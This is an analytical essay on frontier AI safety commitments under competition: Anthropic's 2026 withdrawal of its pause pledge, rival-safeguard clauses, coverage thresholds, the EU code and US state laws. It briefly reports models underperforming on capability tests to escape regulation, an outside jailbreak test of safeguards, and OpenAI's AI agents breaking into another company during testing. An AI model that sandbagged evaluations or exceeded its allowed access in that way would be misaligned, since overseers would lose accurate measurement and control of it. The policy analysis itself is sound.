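A company can change a promise for many reasons, and there is always a rival to blame. To attribute a change to competition, it helps to ask:

- Did the company name competition as a reason? An admission is evidence, but it is also a convenient excuse, because it makes the change look unavoidable.
- Did the change follow a rival's move, such as releasing a powerful model or weakening a safeguard? If it did, competition becomes more likely. If it did not, competition may still be the cause, because in the race argument companies cut safety work in *expectation* of what their rivals will do.
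- Would cost, new evidence or politics explain the change equally well?

Cost is the hardest explanation to separate from competition, because rivals make delay more expensive. A company that postpones a model loses some months of revenue, and if it has a close rival, it may also lose its customers. One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a company with no rivals would have made the same change.

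### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic published the industry's first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and, for each one, a package of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

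On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that commitment. Under the new version it promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which protect mainly against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It lists stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic has openly cited competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors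 are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

But no particular move by a rival set off the change. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company acted on an expectation, which is how the race argument works, but this makes the claim hard to check.

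Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement:

- Test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also left the question open, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
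- Politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but federal policy moved toward competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards were beyond any single company. The announcement cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would also have faced the first and third problems, but it could have dealt with them by waiting, as the old policy required. Ambiguous tests and impossible safeguards explain why Anthropic might have had to pause, but not why it was unwilling to promise to do so. Competition explains that better, along with the revenue any company would lose by not selling a new model.

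The timing suggests that Anthropic also changed the policy because its old obligations were about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model did not cross the policy's next threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make a full case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. The new policy replaces that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do even if the model stayed below the old threshold.

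Anthropic withdrew a promise before it had to keep it, and whether that counts as breaking the promise is disputed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause in the old policy. In the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency", but in October 2024 Anthropic widened it to apply whenever any rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment was conditional in principle, but Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

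Williams and Freund, who work at the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest limit to a promise that a company won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. In return for what it withdrew, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, two of which it had met by April. What concerns Williams and Freund most about these additions is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

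Anthropic also kept two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes the new threshold for speeding up research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

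Neither condition looks easy to meet. A clear lead is unlikely while OpenAI and Anthropic are level at the top, and a single careless competitor is enough to prevent the second condition from being met. The second promise still suits an assurance game, but it depends on reliable evidence about rivals' safeguards.

### Clauses about rivals' safeguards

Other companies have allowed themselves similar leeway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of 13 published frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

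| Company | Date | What the framework allows or considers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Might lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones (replaced in February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones (removed in September 2025) |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
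| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI's clause drew the most criticism, and the company attached conditions to it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises that before adjusting anything, it would confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

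Anthropic and OpenAI both defended their clauses with the reasonable argument that stronger safeguards on one model may prevent very little harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can seldom verify that a rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected, because much of a rival's safety work is invisible from outside. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, every step might look negligible, but the total would be 34% higher.

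The evidence on motive is mixed. The clauses are about rivals by definition, and they spread from one leading company to another within six months, which is consistent with companies copying each other's weaker terms. But as of October 2025 no framework gave competitive disadvantage as a reason. Google DeepMind had removed its broadest line a month earlier, while the race was as intense as ever, though it kept a provision that lets it adjust security for a model if less secure public models are at least as capable. The clauses also only permit companies to loosen their safeguards, and OpenAI's promise to announce any use of its clause gives outsiders at least one way to find out whether it has done so.

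### Shorter tests and delayed access

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also narrowed what the company must test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. This change has no obvious link to a rival's move. A company might drop a test because it is expensive, or because the company has concluded that the danger is not among the most severe.

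The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports from around the same time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Shorter reviews would be expected if the race argument is right. However, OpenAI's updated framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by more thorough reviews, and automated tests can take less time without being worse. To tell whether safety suffered, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped and whether it released models before important results were in.

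In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in testing. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It had also changed a test without updating its policy, and had not designed one set of tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. This weakened the requirement, but the reason is plausible and has nothing to do with rivals.

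In May 2025, Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and also narrowed their security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, but it required less of the company just as the standard came into force. The difficulty of stopping such insiders would explain the change even without pressure from competitors.

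Companies were also slow to let governments test their models. Four leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies may have feared delay, worried about secrecy, or been held up negotiating terms.

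### Promises kept despite competition

The best example of a company keeping a demanding promise is also Anthropic's. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold that required them, and it could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic credits its policy with making the work a priority, and the 2026 revision of the policy left these safeguards in place.

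Competition can also spread good practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic attributes this to its example, though it has an interest in that explanation, and pressure from governments may have contributed. But the frameworks spread before any law required them. California's law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes written promises harder to ignore but may make companies more careful about what they promise.

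An outside test from July 2026 gives more direct evidence on whether developers weaken their safeguards when rivals have weak ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research group FAR.AI tried to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI thus had strong safeguards while two competitors had weak ones, even though Anthropic had already cited the danger of careless rivals and OpenAI had a clause that might have let it relax its safeguards. But blocking requests for help with weapons loses a developer few legitimate sales, so this promise is easier to keep than a promise to pause.

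*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) records that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government asked it to, and that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These delays show that a leading company can hold back a model and remain in business, but they are poor evidence of self-restraint because the government prompted them. OpenAI's halt of a rollout in September 2026 is better evidence, if the company's account is right, though it was about to sign the Accord and had a political reason to look careful.

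Some developers have given outsiders access voluntarily. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. They were the only two of the 16 companies to which Wang and colleagues gave a point for sharing information with government. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the institute's successor, CAISI, in May 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These are real concessions, but a company can usually withdraw access that it granted voluntarily.

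### How strong the case against competition is

The cases differ a good deal in how well they support the claim that competition erodes promises.

| Change | Did the company name competition? | Did it follow a rival's move? | Other explanations | Evidence that competition was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment | Yes | No, it anticipated one | Ambiguous tests, politics, safeguards beyond one company, obligations about to come due | Strong for a contributing cause |
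| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals | It named rivals' weak safeguards, not lost business | It followed similar clauses at two rivals | Little benefit from guarding one model alone | Moderate |
| OpenAI shortens its safety reviews | Not established | Not established | Faster automated tests | Weak |
| Anthropic narrows its insider-security standard | No | No sign of it | Difficulty and cost | Weak |
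| Signatories miss the Seoul deadline | Not established | Not established | Low priority, vague duties, no penalty | Very weak |

Only the first case has both a clear loss of commitment and an admission of why it happened, and even there competition was one of several causes. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Their comments make it more believable that competition influenced the decision, though the same argument is useful to any company that does not want to slow down.

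No case here shows a developer removing a working safeguard because a rival had released a dangerous model. Companies mostly gave up promises about what they would do in the future, and kept the safeguards they could maintain even if rivals did not match them. Anthropic itself found ASL-3 feasible "at reasonable costs" but doubted that the same would hold at higher levels. This fits the race argument, in which a company will accept some safety measures but not ones that would make it fall behind. It also fits the simpler view that companies avoid burdensome promises whether or not they have rivals.

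The evidence would be stronger if a leading developer had faced a long and costly pause under its own rules while a rival caught up. Anthropic withdrew its commitment before that could happen.

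## Deciding who is covered and writing the standard

Anthropic defended dropping its pause commitment by arguing that one company cannot maintain the strongest safeguards alone. A rule that bound every developer would address that argument, provided it covered the right companies and an outsider could tell whether each one had met it. The definition of who is covered and the standard they must meet are both hard to write, and both go out of date as models improve.

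### Where to draw the line

The most common test is training computation, measured in operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers know the number early, so precautions can start before there is a model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect developers to estimate it before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold.

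Some proposals add a financial threshold, which spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance. Anthropic (2026) combines the 10²⁵ threshold with its minimum of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

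Hassabis would use test scores instead, regardless of a model's country of origin or whether its weights are open. Scores come closer to measuring what regulators worry about, but they are available only after someone has built and tested the model.

Four invented developers show the differences:

| Developer | Training computation | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Test scores |
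|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | At the frontier |
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $800 million, with $300 million of it on training | At the frontier |
| Distiller | 5 × 10²⁴ | $30 million | $60 million | Close to the frontier |
| Foreign open-weight lab | 4 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | $500 million | Where the frontier was six months ago |

| Rule | Giant | Start-up | Distiller | Foreign lab |
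|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Missed, unless the Commission designates its model | Covered if it offers the model in the EU |
| Anthropic | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| ARI | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Hassabis | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on how fast the score thresholds rise |

Anthropic's size test does not cover the start-up, even though its model is as capable as the giant's. The start-up could increase its research spending by almost a quarter and remain exempt.

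A developer can distill a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability for relatively little computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer's count of training computation need not include what was used to train the stronger model. It must include the computation that produced the answers, even those the developer discarded, unless the answers are public.

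Suppose the distiller's model has 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trains on 5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The guidelines' approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a stronger model with a trillion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold. But if the stronger model generated ten trillion tokens and the distiller kept only a tenth of them, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold. A developer that buys the answers from a rival may not know the size of the rival's model, so it could not do this calculation accurately.

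Companies that modify someone else's model can also avoid a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A law firm's blog post, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), describes institutions that materially changed a model's capabilities with far less.

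The EU's rule covers the foreign lab because the AI Act applies to companies based anywhere that offer models in the EU, and its open-source exemptions do not extend to models with systemic risk. If the lab refuses to comply, a regulator can restrict its business in the EU but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How thresholds age

A computation threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It becomes too broad as training runs grow and more models cross it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk in the EU's code, assumed the chapter would apply to only five to 15 companies, but they warn that hundreds of models may exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

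The threshold covers too few models as better methods produce the same ability with less computation. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the requirement falls by two-thirds every year (an invented rate). Next year a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below ARI's threshold. After about 2.1 years the requirement would fall below the EU's threshold too. In general, if a model needs *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches a threshold *T* after log(*C*/*T*) / log(*r*) years. The requirement would reach the EU's threshold after 3.3 years if it halved each year, and after one year if it fell tenfold.

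Raising the threshold would exempt developers of ordinary models, but the dangerous model would fall below it sooner, so no single number solves both problems. Spending thresholds have the same weakness. If the dangerous model costs $150 million to train today and that cost also falls by two-thirds a year, it will cost $50 million next year, and a developer that trained nothing else would fall below ARI's spending threshold.

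If test scores determine which models are covered, the regulator must decide whether the threshold should rise as the best models improve. If it rises, a foreign lab's model may escape regulation even though it can do everything that worried regulators six months ago. If it stays fixed, the rule will eventually cover nearly every developer. A fixed threshold makes more sense for abilities that stay dangerous however good other models become, such as helping a novice make a pathogen.

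The EU's approach looks the most durable of the four because it uses computation as a first filter and allows exceptions in both directions. A developer above the computation threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides, and its safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It could cover the distiller this way, but someone must first notice that the distiller's model is dangerous.

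Anthropic and ARI also expect computation to become a worse guide to who should be covered. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and may eventually favor a threshold based on capabilities. ARI wants regular reviews and, in time, a workable definition of a frontier model based on what it can do.

### Who decides how much safety is enough

Once the rule identifies the developers, it must set out what they have to do. The least intrusive option is to let each developer write its own safety framework and hold it to that framework. This uses the developer's knowledge of its own models, but makes compliance easiest for the developer that promises least. Anthropic's proposal is close to this option. It specifies what a framework must describe, including how the developer evaluates each risk and how it can change the framework, but sets no minimum strength for the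 safeguards. An independent evaluator would review the developer's conclusions, but would have no public minimum to compare them with.

ARI would add that minimum. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a regulator would set standards that every framework had to meet. For each listed risk, a framework would have to include:

- the tests the developer uses, and why they are sufficient
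- the test results or model behavior that would require it to respond
- the point at which it would notify federal authorities.

Frameworks would also have to include conditions for stopping development and for stopping deployment. Half of the frameworks METR examined lacked at least one of these, so this requirement alone would make several companies commit to more.

The regulator could raise the minimum but not lower it. It could relax a particular measure that safety research had made unnecessary, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. This would stop developers from weakening their safeguards below the minimum when a rival caught up. They could still drop promises that went beyond the minimum, so the rule would have prevented Anthropic's withdrawal only if the regulator had already made a similar pause compulsory.

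ARI would also let the regulator require stronger measures of every developer once one had shown they were feasible. That would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because rivals would have to follow. But a developer that disliked a measure would have a reason not to show it was feasible.

A third option is to prescribe the tests. Hassabis's standards body would develop assessment protocols, and once these had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Prescribed tests make companies easy to compare and leave less room for argument about whether a model has passed. But a model that passes may still have dangers the tests don't cover, and its developer has little legal reason to look for them.

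The regulator could instead set only an outcome, such as a maximum chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and leave the method to the developer. This encourages developers to find cheaper and better safeguards, and it works well where regulators can measure the harm, as with pollution. But a catastrophe that has not happened leaves no harm to measure, so an auditor would have to rely on the developer's estimate of the risk. An outcome standard for the worst dangers therefore also needs minimum rules for how to make that estimate.

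### The EU's standard in force

The AI Act sets duties in law and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Its broadest category is the general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must:

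- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the law. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show compliance by other means. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

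The safety chapter requires each company to define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to say which safeguards each tier requires. The company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for errors such as tests that failed to reveal the model's full abilities. It must have its framework ready at least two weeks before release and reassess it at least once a year.

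An outsider can easily check that the tiers exist and that the company met its deadlines. It is harder to judge whether the tiers are in the right place, because the code lets the company propose and justify its own limit for acceptable risk. The chapter is therefore stricter than a framework a company can write as it likes, but it leaves more to the company than ARI's minimum would.

Even the procedural rules needed explaining. The code tells companies to define clear responsibilities for managing risk. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than 15 months after the code, interprets this requirement and offers a detailed checklist.

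The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but these rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

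The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the model rules, prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If those fail, it can demand information, test a model, order safeguards, impose fines or have a model withdrawn. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

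It is too early to know whether the standard has made companies safer. An open letter that Uuk summarizes warns that the standard's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Verification matters even when developers are honest, because the guidelines allow a 30% error in estimates of training computation. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

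### Rewriting a vague promise

Hassabis suggests that frontier developers should be encouraged to maintain "strong internal cybersecurity". An auditor could not decide whether a company had done so, because the phrase does not say which attackers the company must keep out or what would prove it. The promise could be rewritten like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Goal | The developer can protect the weights of its covered models from ten professional hackers who have three months, €1 million and good attack infrastructure, but no inside access. |
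| Evidence | An independent team with those resources tries to copy a decoy file that has the same protection as the weights. The developer passes if the team fails. |
| Deadline | The developer passes before it begins training its first covered model, and again at least every 12 months. |
| Responsible person | A named executive who does not run research or product development signs the team's full report and sends it to the oversight body within ten days of the test. |

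The description of the attackers closely follows the safety chapter's definition of outside hackers who do not work for a state. The chapter also separates the executive who monitors risk from those who run research and products. The decoy test and the exact time limits are invented, and a regulator could choose others.

An auditor could now decide by checking the date of the test, the team's independence and resources, the decoy's protection, the result and the signature. The requirement is also narrower than the original promise. Separate requirements would have to cover dishonest employees and state hackers, and a pass shows only that one team failed to get in.

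Precision costs money, which is a reason to decide who the standard covers and what it requires at the same time. A €1 million test would take about 0.2% of the revenue of a company at Anthropic's $500 million threshold, but more than 3% of the distiller's. The chapter offers one way to limit such costs, by waiving its security requirements for any model less capable than one people can already download.

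### How coverage rules and standards fail

Developers can train a model on a test's questions, or very similar ones, until a good score is weak evidence of the model's real abilities. It is a warning sign when a model does well on public tests but much worse on tests its developer has never seen. Hassabis therefore wants the standards body to develop its own secret tests and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter at first.

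When test scores determine coverage, developers are tempted to underperform on them, because a low score keeps them outside the rules. Hassabis expects the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" to attract developers. That is plausible while the scheme is voluntary, but less so once failing an assessment can keep a model off the market. Regulators should be suspicious if a model does much better for paying customers than it did in the tests that decided its status.

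Rules can also go out of date as models change. The signs of this are serious incidents involving models below the threshold and a growing number of companies above it whose models are no longer near the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell by two-thirds a year, it would drop to a third of its starting level between annual reviews and to a ninth between reviews two years apart. More frequent reviews would keep the rules more up to date but make it harder for companies to plan.

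Incumbents may draw the scope of regulation to suit themselves. Gondwe (2026) points out in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google proposes a special regulator for extreme dangers but would leave most everyday harms to existing law. Gondwe worries about gradual harms, such as AI summaries that reduce a local newspaper's visitors and advertising income without clearly copying any one article. In Europe, a group of lawmakers alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened the public transparency and risk assessment provisions of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

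One way to check for self-interest is to ask which companies and products a proposed boundary leaves out. By that test Anthropic's size threshold looks fairly innocent, since it would exempt the start-up that competes with the giant. The choice of risks deserves the same scrutiny, because developers may neglect a risk that is not on the list. Three lists differ in ways that matter:

| Risk | Anthropic's proposal | ARI's blueprint | EU safety chapter |
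|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated research | Listed | Listed, for AI research | Treated as a possible source of other risks |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not listed | Listed | Listed |

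Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and that the list may need to change. A short list helps a new regulator concentrate its few experts on the worst dangers. But leaving out manipulation is convenient for any company with a popular chatbot, and OpenAI had already made its own manipulation tests optional in 2025.

To avoid missing risks, the safety chapter requires companies to assess four listed risks in every case and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The search for other risks is harder to audit, because a company can always say that it looked and found nothing. ARI would let the regulator add risks as they emerge but not remove any from the original list, because that list would be written into the statute.

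## Safeguards inside the company and duties to disclose

A written standard does little unless someone in the company can hold back a model that fails it, and people outside find out if no one does. Developers have set up safety teams, board committees and trusts to hold back such models, but most of these bodies depend on the company they are supposed to restrain. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that help people outside find out. But only California's incident-reporting rule was in force when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in July 2026, and it apparently did not apply.

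### Checks inside the company

| Check | Who appoints it | What it can stop | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Management | Nothing by itself | OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. |
| Responsible officer | The company | At Anthropic, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are adequate. | No widely known case of a veto |
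| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, because it only gave advice | Google dissolved it after nine days. |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Its own members | Anything, since it controlled the company | It dismissed the chief executive, who was back within five days. |
| OpenAI's safety committee, since 2025 | The board of OpenAI's foundation | The release of a model | The July 2026 break-in happened during internal testing. |
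| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | No release directly, but it can elect a majority of the company's board | Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. |

A safety team usually learns of problems first because it runs the tests. But management hires the team, sets its budget and can close it. OpenAI closed one of its safety teams after the team's leaders resigned, one of them complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety.

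Naming a responsible officer makes it clear who made the decision when something goes wrong. Anthropic proposes that every safety framework name the officer accountable for it and that developers certify their compliance each year. The proposal does not require the officer to be independent of research and product development. In October 2024 Anthropic gave its own equivalent role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He is senior enough to be heard, but the role may require him to slow down research that he leads.

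Google's council had eight outside members and was due to meet four times a year. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member declined to serve. Google cancelled the council on 4 April 2019, before its first meeting. The episode shows how easily a company can abolish a body that has no legal standing, but not how Google would have treated the council's advice, because the dispute was about who belonged on it.

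OpenAI's board had far more power. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the dispute was not about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but better evidence that a board's legal authority may not be enough when staff and the main investor oppose it, especially if the board explains little to the public.

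Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt a release. OpenAI made commitments about these powers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which would make it harder to weaken the committee quietly. But at the outset nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The power to halt a release also does little to prevent damage that a model causes before release. The Accord relies on board committees too, so it may have the same gap.

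Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and can elect a majority of its directors, who can replace the chief executive. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, its policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees may have agreed with the change, so it does not prove they were powerless. Their newer right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports may matter more in practice, because they can use it without replacing anyone.

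### What three states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

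| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits required from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
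| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
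| First yearly summary of incidents due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The three laws define their scope in the same way. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. (Levi and colleagues attribute some different thresholds to New York, but these do not appear in the final text.)

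Of the four hypothetical developers in the previous section, only the giant has every duty. The start-up must publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. It faces no fine under these laws if it fails to report, because the fines apply only to large developers. The distiller and the foreign lab are below the computation threshold.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule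 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, and it allowed the withdrawal.

Before or at release, a large developer must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. These requirements let outsiders notice when something is missing. In September 2026 The Midas Project, a small watchdog group with no access to OpenAI, alleged that the company had released new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only a court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

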